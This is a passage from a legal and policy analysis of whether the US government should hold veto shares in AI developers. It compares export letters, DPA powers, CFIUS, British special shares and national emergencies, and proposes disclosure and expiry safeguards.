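It is unclear what law would let the government acquire either kind of share. The Treasury bought stock in banks and carmakers during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, but it used money that Congress had provided for the rescue. The recent purchases have a weaker legal basis. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, argues that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its holdings, which include 15% of MP Materials and 10% of Trilogy Metals, and that the likely justifications fail.

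The government's veto share in US Steel has a stronger legal basis, because Section 721 lets the executive branch "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to deal with the risk that a foreign takeover creates. The government cannot use Section 721 to justify a share in a developer that has no foreign deal under review.

That leaves two ways for the government to get a veto share. Congress could authorize the government to hold such shares and specify which decisions they may cover, or a developer could offer one voluntarily, at no cost to the government. Even with a voluntary offer, officials would need legal authority to hold and use the share. An existing statute forbids agencies to acquire a corporation to act as a federal agency unless Congress has specifically allowed it, but taking a single veto share probably does not count as such an acquisition.

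A veto over model releases could also create a constitutional problem that the US Steel deal did not have. The government may not make a benefit conditional on giving up a constitutional right. The Harvard comment finds that the US Steel terms affect no such right, which seems correct for plant closures and steel prices. But if a developer had to accept a veto over its releases to keep its federal contracts, it could argue that releasing a model is protected expression, which is an unsettled question.

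### How much the share would add

A veto share arguably adds little. Officials delayed GPT-5.6 with a request and took Fable off the market with a letter. CFIUS already covers foreign buyers. The Harvard comment notes that many of the US Steel terms had appeared in earlier CFIUS agreements, and that a company has to consent to them. A developer would probably not agree to a permanent veto unless the government already had strong leverage over it, and such a government could probably get the particular concessions it wanted without a share.

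A veto share would give the government control of peacetime corporate decisions without an emergency finding. Officials could use it to stop an American company from selling itself to another American company, or to directly forbid it to train a model in Texas for use in Texas, neither of which any existing security law lets them do.

A veto share can give the government power well beyond the finding that justified it, as it did at US Steel. The government found that a particular takeover threatened national security, and courts may not review a president's finding of that kind. The share lets a later administration refuse a plant closure in 2034 without a new finding, and for reasons that may have nothing to do with Japanese ownership.

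The Harvard comment counts this flexibility as an advantage. An ordinary CFIUS agreement sets fixed limits, whereas the holder of a veto can listen to the company's reasons and allow a sensible change. That would be useful in AI, where a fixed limit such as 10^26 operations can be out of date within two years. But a fixed limit is easier to plan around, because under a consent rule the company has to guess what the official will want. The comment goes too far in claiming that the share obliges the company to act loyally in the government's interest. Directors generally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, and one share with no economic value does not make them agents of the state. The comment also says that veto shares may only rarely be the right solution.

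How much a veto share would add therefore depends on the decision. It would add little to the government's power to briefly delay a product sold online worldwide, because officials can already get such a delay by request or export letter. It would add far more power over a domestic merger or a training run. It would add almost nothing to the government's ability to get information or priority service, since the Defense Production Act already provides both.

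### The EU and Britain

In Europe, ordinary statutes already provide some of these powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use these powers without an emergency or a foreign buyer, so a veto share would add less control over releases there than in the United States. A member state that wanted a veto share would also face a legal obstacle, because the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled that governments' golden shares in privatized companies unlawfully restricted the free movement of capital. Britain has no comparable power to stop a release, and its AI Security Institute depends on developers'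 cooperation to test their models. But under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can block a takeover on security grounds even when the buyer is British, and buyers in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must notify the government in advance. A veto share in a British developer would therefore add little control over who owned the company but a good deal over what it trained and released. The British government has long held such shares, called special shares, in the defense manufacturers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce.

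## Whether a standing veto would make intervention more frequent

A veto share would extend the government's reach, and it would also make refusing so easy that officials might block plans they would otherwise have let pass. Whether they would depends on how officials use a power that is always available, and the American and British governments have had such powers for decades.

### The cost of acting

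Officials tend to step in when stopping a company's plan seems worth the trouble. That trouble includes making a legal finding, drafting an order, risking a loss in court, and facing criticism from Congress, investors and the press. A standing veto can be used without an emergency, a finding or a new order, so it removes most of the legal work and risk but leaves the criticism.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 20 disputes arise between the government and a developer over several years, with stakes of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The government acts when the stake exceeds the burden of acting. Under existing law that burden is 15, made up of 6 for findings and paperwork, 5 for the risk in court and 4 for the criticism, so the government acts in the five disputes with stakes of 16 to 20. If a veto share removes everything except the criticism, the burden falls to 4 and the government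 acts in 16 disputes.

The 11 extra interventions are all in less important disputes, and the average stake falls from 18 to 12.5. That may be an improvement, since under existing law a dangerous release with a stake of 14 would go ahead only because stopping it was too much trouble. But officials compare the stake with their own effort in intervening, not with the company's loss, so a power that is easier to use also lets them stop plans that are worth far more to the company and its customers than to the state.

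How much more often the government would intervene depends on how the stakes are spread across disputes. If ten disputes had a stake of 2 and ten had a stake of 18, a veto that lowered the threshold for intervening from 15 to 4 would change nothing, because the government would still act only in the ten with a stake of 18. A veto increases intervention most when many disputes are of middling importance. That is probably true of model releases, since officials could find some cause for concern in almost any powerful new model.

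A consent rule also changes what happens when officials do nothing. Under export law, a launch goes ahead unless officials send a letter, so an understaffed office lets launches through. A veto share would require their consent, so understaffing would delay launches instead.

### Refusals that companies anticipate

A company that expects a refusal may not bother to ask. Suppose the developer's managers correctly predict 12 of the 16 refusals and drop those plans.

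| | Existing law | Veto, nothing anticipated | Veto, 12 refusals anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the government formally stops | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| Plans the company drops beforehand | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| All plans stopped | 5 | 16 | 16 |

Counting only formal refusals would suggest that intervention had fallen from five cases to four, when it had more than tripled. Managers will also guess wrong, and might drop a harmless plan with a stake of 3 because they cannot tell how officials would see it. Or they might redesign a plan until officials like it, and the files would then record the government's influence as an approval. Sometimes a threat is enough to change a company's plans, as it may have been at US Steel's Granite City plant.

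Existing powers have this effect too, because developers already consider what they expect to lose by refusing a request. The zero in the table's column for existing law is therefore too low. The effect should be stronger with a veto, because a developer that went ahead anyway would have less chance of winning in court.

A low count of vetoes could therefore mean that the government is restrained or that the company has stopped making requests it expects to be refused. Restraint is the more likely explanation if refusals fall while requests keep rising, but if both fall, the company is more likely to be holding back requests.

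### Rated orders and defense money

The Defense Production Act contains one of the most heavily used standing powers in American law. According to GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 study by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, the Defense Department placed about 2.1 million rated orders in the seven fiscal years from 2018 to 2024. That matches Baker's figure of 300,000 a year. But the department rates every procurement contract, and its officials estimated the total from the number of prime contracts, so the figure does not mean that officials decided that often to put the government first. Agencies do not know whether a given rating made a company delay anyone else's order.

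Agencies used the allocation power only once in those seven years, for the April 2020 order on medical supplies. The health department relied on that order to make two companies sell their imported masks to the government. A rating takes a few lines on a contract, while an allocation order requires findings and a lot of argument. The difference in use is roughly what one would expect if agencies use a power more when it takes less work. But the powers also serve different purposes, and the government buys things far more often than it needs to ration them.

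Ease of use cannot be the whole explanation, because other agencies had the same simple procedure and seldom used it. The health department placed 82 ratings in the period and the Commerce Department 13. They bought much less for national defense, and they had no habit of rating everything. Use of a veto share might follow either pattern. An office that reviewed AI models every day would probably treat consent as a routine step in every launch, as the Pentagon does with ratings. But a president who held the share personally might ignore most launches and intervene in a few.

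Title III, the act's funding power, shows how a power can come to serve new purposes. GAO counted 222 Title III investments from 2018 to 2024, worth about $3.2 billion. The Defense Department made 208 of them, mostly for defense needs such as missiles, electronics and strategic materials, although the largest category was pandemic relief. The Energy Department spent $250 million on electric heat pumps.

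By October 2026 the Defense Production Act had become "a piggy bank of sorts", according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Congress had set aside $1 billion for it in July 2025. The administration announced $42 million for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. It had earlier set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California.

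Looser legal requirements seem to have helped. A president normally has to determine that an investment is needed to avert a shortfall, which defense officials told GAO takes six to 12 months. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) points out that Trump used the national energy emergency he declared in January 2025 to waive the act's limits on such investments, and that the waiver requires only a declared emergency. But the waiver alone cannot explain the spread, because the new money from Congress must have mattered too, and Trump still issued formal determinations in April 2026 that natural gas and grid equipment were essential to defense.

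Some of the October announcements also had obvious political uses. A Republican congressman in a close race backed the pipeline, and Vice President JD Vance announced support for a Texas refinery on a trip to campaign for a Senate candidate. In the cost model, the stake is whatever matters to the officials involved, which can include votes.

This history is a warning to AI developers that, unless a charter limits the grounds for refusal, officials could block a model release over jobs, energy prices or a quarrel with the chief executive. The funding record is a poor guide to how often they would do so, because it depends on companies applying for subsidies, and no company would apply for a refusal.

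### National emergencies

Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies" in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. Later history gives him some support. According to Little, a Senate committee found in 1973 that four outdated national emergencies were still in effect, including one over the banks from 1933. Congress ended them with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which also introduced annual renewal.

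The number of national emergencies in effect grew anyway. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reported a Congressional Research Service count of 30 in February 2019, and FAS (2021) reported 38 two years later. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists every declaration since 1979 and its renewals. Based on those dates, at least 47 emergencies were in force on June 24, 2026, and 24 of them were more than ten years old. The status of several others is unclear because presidents neither renewed nor ended them.

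One of these unclear cases is a 2020 emergency over foreign threats to the electricity grid. Trump declared a new emergency on the same subject in August 2026, in The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). In November he renewed the oldest emergency, declared 47 years earlier over Iran. The renewal notice, The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), is about a page long, and the main reason it gives is that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized".

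An annual expiry date evidently does little to limit a power that the president can renew alone with a short notice. The US Steel vetoes on plant closures and salaries have a much stronger limit, because they lapse on fixed dates and extending them would require changing the charter.

The number of emergencies is a less reliable measure of how often the government intervenes, because one emergency can support thousands of blocked transactions or almost none. Presidents have kept renewing the 2003 emergency over Iraq, for example, even though a 2014 order ended its substantive provisions. An emergency in force, like a veto share, gives the government a power that it may not use.

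New declarations are a better measure of use, and they vary widely between presidents. From 1981 to January 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared that many in his first month back in office. Diamond, a critic of the administration, counts emergency orders that do not rely on IEEPA and finds that Trump issued roughly as many in one year as any other president this century did in four or eight. His count is crude because it includes any order or proclamation that contains the word "emergency", but the difference is large.

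The main statute changed little over those years, so a drop in legal obstacles cannot explain the jump. Diamond thinks earlier presidents mostly restrained themselves, keeping these powers for real crises. The model that predicts more intervention when obstacles fall leaves this out unless self-restraint counts as an obstacle, and one election can remove that restraint. A developer that granted a veto share to a cautious administration would have no say over who held it next.

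### British takeover reviews and special shares

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is a closer comparison because buyers in its listed sectors must wait for clearance, which ministers can refuse without declaring an emergency.

Notifications have risen every year, from 865 in 2022-23 to 906 in 2023-24, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, and then to 1,143 and 1,324 in the next two years, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). In the last of those years, final orders, which impose conditions on a deal or prohibit it, fell from 17 to nine, or about one for every 147 notifications. Only one of the nine blocked an acquisition outright, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). Ministers called in 60 deals for closer examination that year and cleared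 44 after such an examination, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026).

These figures are the best evidence against the claim that a power that is easy to use must lead to frequent refusals. Requests rose while interventions fell, which points to restraint more than anticipation, and Dechert suggests that the government may be getting more selective. Ministers even propose to give up some of the power by narrowing compulsory notification in AI, although they would widen it for data centers, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

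Still, about 86% of the notifications were compulsory, so their number mostly reflects how many deals companies went ahead with. If a lawyer advised a client to find another buyer because ministers would object, the deal never entered the figures. The government must publish a notice of each final order but need not publish anything about an individual deal before then, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). Two years is also too short a period for the final orders to show a trend.

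The British system is also more constrained than a veto share with no conditions attached. Ministers may intervene only to deal with a national security risk, they have to meet deadlines, and companies can ask a court to review the decision. Those limits may partly explain the low refusal rate, so it does not show how often officials would refuse without them.

British special shares have fewer such limits. Ministers created many of them during the privatizations of the 1980s and 1990s. The government does not appear to publish how often it has used them, but there are few well-known cases. In 1988 it threatened to use its share in the oil company Britoil to block a takeover by BP, then allowed the takeover in return for assurances about how BP would run the business. In 1989 it gave up its share in the carmaker Jaguar early, which allowed Ford to buy the company. In 1996 ministers said they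 would use their share in the electricity generator National Power to block a takeover by the American utility Southern Company, which then dropped the idea.

In all three of these prominent episodes, which occurred within about a decade, the government got what it wanted, or chose to step aside, before any vote or formal refusal. A count of formal vetoes would miss most of this influence. The government's share in BAE Systems is an even clearer example. It protects a rule in the company's articles that bars any foreign investor from holding more than 15%. No public refusal under the share is known, presumably because no foreign buyer expects to get past the rule.

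Special shares have mostly covered changes in ownership, which are rare. They show that a narrow veto can go unused for decades, but they are weak evidence about a veto over releases or training runs, for which a developer would need approval several times a year.

The number of companies with such arrangements could grow too. In *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, Smitson (2026) thinks the Pentagon's new stake in a tungsten business looks like a golden share. Most of the 34 deals probably carry no comparable veto. But each one that does gives officials tested clauses for the next negotiation, which makes a veto easier to acquire as well as easier to use.

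### Reasons a veto might stay rare

A short list of reserved matters would limit the increase. If the charter in the illustration covered only three of the 20 disputes, with stakes of 3, 9 and 18, officials would ignore the first and would have acted in the third even without a veto. The veto would add one intervention, rather than 11, to the original five.

The list has to cover few actual decisions, not just contain few items. "Merger" and "model release" are one item each, but a developer might merge once in its history, while Anthropic released versions of Mythos in April, June and September 2026. A charter could also make the veto harder to use by requiring a written finding that the plan threatens national security. If that raised the threshold for intervening from 4 to 10, the government would act in ten of the 20 disputes, still twice as many as under existing law.

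Defenders of a veto share can also reply that existing powers are easy to use. The Commerce Department sent its letter about Fable three days after the model's release, and two White House offices limited GPT-5.6 just by asking. If the burden of acting under existing law is 6 rather than 15, the government already acts in 14 of the 20 disputes, and a veto adds only two. The growth in emergencies and in DPA spending supports this view.

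This reply is much weaker for domestic mergers and training runs, where existing powers do little. Intervening in those decisions is now close to prohibitively difficult, and a veto would make it almost effortless, so intervention would probably increase most there.

A clearly defined veto might also replace cruder methods, such as those the government used on Anthropic in 2026. If officials could hold back a single model for three days while they tested it, six such holds would add up to the same delay as the 18-day export order. The government would intervene more often, but each intervention would do much less harm.

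That would happen only if the government stopped using the cruder methods, and a veto share would not oblige it to. Congress could change this by authorizing veto shares in a law that also barred export letters aimed at domestic releases. A developer negotiating on its own could ask for a similar promise but would have trouble holding a later administration to it.

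## Whether a standing veto would make intervention harder to see and challenge

More frequent intervention would matter less if the public could see each case and a court could review it. Existing powers often allow neither, even though Congress wrote most of them into statutes. With a veto share, anyone could read in the charter which decisions need the government's consent, but the government might use the share without leaving a public record.

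### What officials must publish

Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations under the act from the ordinary rulemaking procedure but imposes a similar one. It requires officials to publish a regulation and take comments for at least 30 days, unless urgent circumstances justify a temporary rule. These requirements don't apply to an order sent to one company, so Hegseth could have sent Anthropic a rated order in February 2026 without publishing it.

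Other parts of the act require more openness. The president must publish any designation of a scarce material that nobody may hoard. Officials must send congressional committees a justification and the financial terms within 30 days of a Title III funding decision. An interagency committee reports annually on plans, recommendations and current rules for rated orders and allocations, but it does not have to list the orders. Answers to a section 705 survey stay confidential if the company asks.

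IEEPA leaves a much better record. The president must publish the emergency declaration, tell Congress immediately which powers he is using and why, and report again every six months. Both supply-chain statutes require notice to Congress but not to the public.

Export letters to single companies are confidential. The government had not disclosed its June order when Anthropic announced it (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). An official then confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

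| Power | Must officials publish its use? | Must they tell Congress? | How outsiders have learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA rated order or allocation | Not a single order | Only plans and rules, once a year | Agency statements and estimates |
| IEEPA | Yes, the declaration | Yes, at once and every six months | Official notices |
| Supply-chain designation | No | Yes, sometimes in a classified notice | Hegseth's post and the lawsuits |
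| Export letter | No | Only a general annual report | Anthropic's announcement |
| Informal request | No | No | Leaks and company statements |
| Veto-share refusal | No | No | A newspaper report about US Steel |

A veto share has one advantage that the table leaves out, which is that anyone can find out which decisions need consent and who gives it. A Delaware charter is a public record, and the letter in which Trump named the officials who would use the US Steel share appeared in the Federal Register. But the national security agreement behind the share is secret, because section 721 makes CFIUS material confidential. According to the Harvard comment, Nippon Steel has disclosed only the agreement's key provisions.

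US Steel had already announced the Granite City shutdown, so outsiders could at least see it reverse the decision. If a developer changed its plans for a model it had not announced, outsiders would see no reversal.

Securities law fills only part of this gap. A listed developer would have to disclose the charter amendment that created the share, usually within four business days, but a veto under the share is not among the events that require such a report. The company might still choose to disclose the veto, but the Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence violates the main antifraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. A privately held developer would have even fewer disclosure duties.

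### Who can sue

A company that receives a formal order has the most options for challenging intervention. In California, Anthropic sued 18 agencies and 17 officials, according to *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026). It argued that the government had retaliated against its speech, exceeded its legal authority and denied it due process. It also called Trump's directive a bill of attainder, an act that punishes a named party without a trial.

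A developer could probably also challenge an agency's DPA order under the Administrative Procedure Act, because section 709 of the DPA overrides that Act's rulemaking provisions but not its judicial review provisions. The export control statute overrides both.

An Intel investor is testing how far shareholders can use corporate law to challenge a government stake. In August 2025 the government took about 9.9% of Intel in return for releasing roughly $8.9 billion, much of it in grants already awarded. The investor, Richard Paisner, asked to inspect the company's records of the deal, but Intel refused, saying he had shown no credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. In March 2026 he sued the directors and Commerce Secretary Lutnick on the company's behalf, alleging that the board had given away $11 billion of stock in response to extortionate threats, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative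 Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). The Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware's corporate court to a federal one in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported.

An older case shows how such a suit can fail. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A large shareholder sued, and a trial judge found that the government had no authority to demand the stock. But an appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because only AIG had the right to bring it, and AIG's board had chosen not to sue.

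A developer's shareholders would face an added difficulty in challenging a veto, because the directors would not have made the decision. The shareholders could challenge the board for accepting the veto share or for failing to contest a veto, but courts give directors wide discretion over whether to sue. Delaware law imposes duties on shareholders who control a company, but generally not on those who only exercise a contractual veto.

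Customers and researchers waiting for the model would usually have no claim. They could request documents under the Freedom of Information Act if an agency held the share, although the agency could withhold confidential business information. If the president and his White House staff handled the veto, the act would not apply. The public generally cannot request a president's records until five years after he leaves office.

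### Whether a refusal is reviewable as government action

The Constitution should still apply when an official uses a veto share to refuse consent. Officials might argue that refusing is an ordinary corporate act, since the Constitution usually doesn't restrain private shareholders. But in 1995 the Supreme Court held that the government could not escape the First Amendment by running passenger trains through Amtrak, a corporation it had created and controlled. A developer with one government veto share would remain a private company, but the official who refused consent would still be using public power.

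It is less certain that a court could review the refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act defines a license to include an agency's "approval", so a developer could argue that officials had denied it a license to launch. That argument would not work if the president made the decision himself, because the president is not an agency. It would work better against the Commerce official who now exercises the US Steel veto.

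The developer would also need a legal standard for the court to apply. If the charter let the holder refuse for any reason, a judge might conclude that the decision was entirely the holder's. In 1988, the Supreme Court took roughly that view of the CIA director's power to dismiss employees, but it still allowed constitutional claims.

The government could also argue that the charter is a contract. Large claims for money under federal contracts go to the Court of Federal Claims, which usually cannot order officials to act. If a judge agreed that the dispute was contractual, the developer might find no court that could order the government to consent.

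A due process claim against a veto would be weaker than one against a formal order. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply when the president ordered it to give up wind farm projects. Ralls already owned those projects, whereas the developer would have agreed in its charter not to launch without the government's consent. Courts have not settled whether companies can bring other constitutional claims, such as free speech, against CFIUS actions, according to the Harvard comment. That would matter if the share was created by a CFIUS deal.

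If the government held a standing veto, a developer could probably still bring a retaliation claim in principle. In a 1996 case about a Kansas trash hauler, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts for criticizing officials, even when the contract can end without cause. There is no obvious reason to give the government more freedom to retaliate as a shareholder than as a customer.

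The developer would struggle to prove the claim, however. It would have to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the refusal, and it would still lose if the government proved that officials would have refused anyway. Judge Lin could infer retaliation against Anthropic partly from the Pentagon's memorandum justifying the designation. If the charter didn't require reasons, officials would write no such document and could later cite any plausible security concern.

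The success of a legal challenge would also depend largely on the court. A court that deferred to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case, would have almost nothing to review in an unexplained veto.

### A 60-day hold through three channels

Suppose a publicly traded developer plans to launch an unannounced model on March 1. On February 26, officials decide to keep it off the market until April 30. They can send an export letter, ask the developer to wait, or refuse consent under a veto share. Assume the developer cannot separate its foreign users from its American ones, so an export letter would stop the whole launch.

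Unlike the June order to Anthropic, this letter doesn't cut off any existing customers, so the developer can obey it quietly, and outsiders may learn of it only through a leak or a lawsuit. If the developer sues on March 3, the court docket will probably reveal the dispute within days, even if the judge seals the letter.

A request leaves less evidence. The GPT-5.6 request became public through a leak. But if a developer told few of its employees about a request, it could describe a two-month delay as extra testing, and that might be partly true.

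With a veto share, a journalist who noticed the delay could learn from the company's charter whom to ask, but neither the shareholder nor the company would have to answer. A large listed company that reports quarterly normally has 40 days after the quarter ends to file, so its report for January to March would be due on May 10, ten days after the hold ended, and might not mention the refusal.

| | Export letter | Request | Veto share |
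|---|---|---|---|
| Known before the dispute | The law, and its use on Anthropic | Earlier requests that leaked | That this developer needs consent, and from whom |
| Known on March 1 | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Known by April 30 | A court docket if the company sues, otherwise leaks | Leaks or the company's account | Leaks or the company's account |
| Evidence for a court | A letter citing legal grounds | Emails and notes of calls | The application, and a refusal or no reply |

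For an unannounced model, the choice of channel makes little difference to what outsiders learn during the hold. If the model were already on sale, customers would notice its withdrawal at once in all three cases, though they might not know who was responsible. The channels differ more in what the public knows beforehand and what the company can show a judge.

### Private board business or published rules

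Critics of a veto share can argue that it would move a public dispute into private board meetings. Directors keep their discussions confidential, and a lawyer's advice on whether to resist the government is privileged. The D&O Diary notes that the government can be a company's regulator, grant provider, customer and shareholder at once. When directors give in to the government, other shareholders may be unable to tell whether they are protecting the company or its relations with officials.

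The government's record as an investor supports the critics. It had made about 30 equity deals but offered "few, if any, details" on how it structured them, according to *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by a former Pentagon official who supports some government stakes. The Cato Institute reported that the Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that the Pentagon "has not been forthcoming" with Congress about its investments. Most of these deals probably include no veto, but they show that government ownership does not guarantee disclosure.

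Defenders of a standing veto can answer that it should be compared with how officials treated AI developers in 2026, when they made requests by phone and kept their review framework private. A charter would at least tell everyone, including smaller rivals and foreign customers, which decisions the government could block. The company would have to apply for consent, which would create a file that a court or a congressional committee could demand. Managers would also no longer have to present compliance as voluntary.

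Defenders of a veto share are right that a charter makes the government's power clearer. They are less convincing about how that power is used, because a published list of reserved matters doesn't show when the government has refused something. They also assume that officials would stop making informal requests by phone. An official with a veto could still make them, and the company would have more reason to comply. A share with terms like US Steel's would therefore probably make intervention harder to see overall, though better terms could reverse that.

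### Safeguards

Section 708 of the DPA already sets strict disclosure rules for the voluntary agreements that officials can sponsor among competitors. Because competitors who meet could easily form a cartel, officials must announce meetings seven days ahead and keep a verbatim transcript while they develop an agreement. The attorney general must publish a finding that no less anticompetitive method would reasonably work, and Congress gets a copy of the agreement. Officials can keep some records secret, but anyone refused them can ask a federal judge to examine them privately and order their release.

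A veto share could borrow several of these terms. The most useful would require the holder to give written reasons for a veto by a deadline, with silence counting as consent. The holder would have to identify the risk and explain why a milder condition would not work. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* similarly proposes asking whether another tool would serve the purpose better than a government equity stake, and warns that stakes without a clear purpose can become "rule by deal".

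A dated explanation would make it harder for officials to change their reasons later, even if they wrote the same vague paragraph every time. A developer alleging retaliation could also compare the stated reasons with how the veto holder had treated its competitors.

Publication can be delayed and still be required. Officials who close a meeting held to carry out a section 708 agreement can announce it afterward, but they must do so within ten days. Under a similar rule, the public would learn of the February 26 refusal by March 8, more than seven weeks before the hold ended. The veto holder could keep the technical reasons secret until banks and other potential victims had fixed the weakness. Early notice would still reveal to competitors that a new model existed, so some developers would probably prefer secrecy too.

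Reports to Congress are easier to add but do less. If the holder had 30 days to report, as under Title III, committees would learn of the hold in the example by March 28, about halfway through it. An annual report could arrive long after the hold ended. A committee cannot overrule a refusal, though its questions might discourage a poorly justified one. The details of a reporting requirement also matter. For example, the House's DPA bill would raise the threshold for notifying Congress of loans and loan guarantees from $50 million to $100 million, but would also stop presidents from waiving the notice, according to the Congressional Research Service.

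A Senate defense bill would go further on ownership by requiring the Pentagon to review its holdings and certify that it has no board seat or "any other form of voting representation or control" in those companies, according to Government Executive (2026). That would probably rule out a Pentagon veto share, but not one held by the president or the Commerce Department. The Cato Institute (2026) considers such limits better than none but objects that the bill would give the Pentagon a permanent legal route to ownership. The same objection would apply to a law authorizing veto shares, however many safeguards it included.

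Each refusal should have an expiry date, as should the share. The House bill (US House of Representatives, 2026) would limit the president's control of a civilian market to one year. He could extend it by up to 180 days only if he personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential. A launch veto could lapse after 60 days unless the holder gave new reasons. Presidents routinely renew national emergencies, which suggests that the holder should not be able to extend a refusal alone. Section 708 agreements expire after five years unless the official in charge and the attorney general both justify them again.

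An independent holder is the hardest safeguard to create. The US Steel share comes with a board seat for what the Harvard comment calls an independent director, but Trump gave the seat to a Commerce Department lawyer and can replace him. Congress could give a developer's share to a separate agency, although the Supreme Court has been expanding the president's power to remove agency heads. A private trustee would be better protected from political pressure, but its refusal might not count as government action, so the developer could lose its retaliation and due process claims.

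The deadline for written reasons and the ten-day notice would do the most to meet the critics' objection, because the company could enforce the deadline by launching if the holder missed it. With both rules, a veto would be easier to see and challenge than the requests of 2026. Neither rule would expose a phone call that persuaded managers not to apply. The charter could cover such calls by requiring the company to log every contact with the holder about a reserved matter and publish the number of contacts each year.
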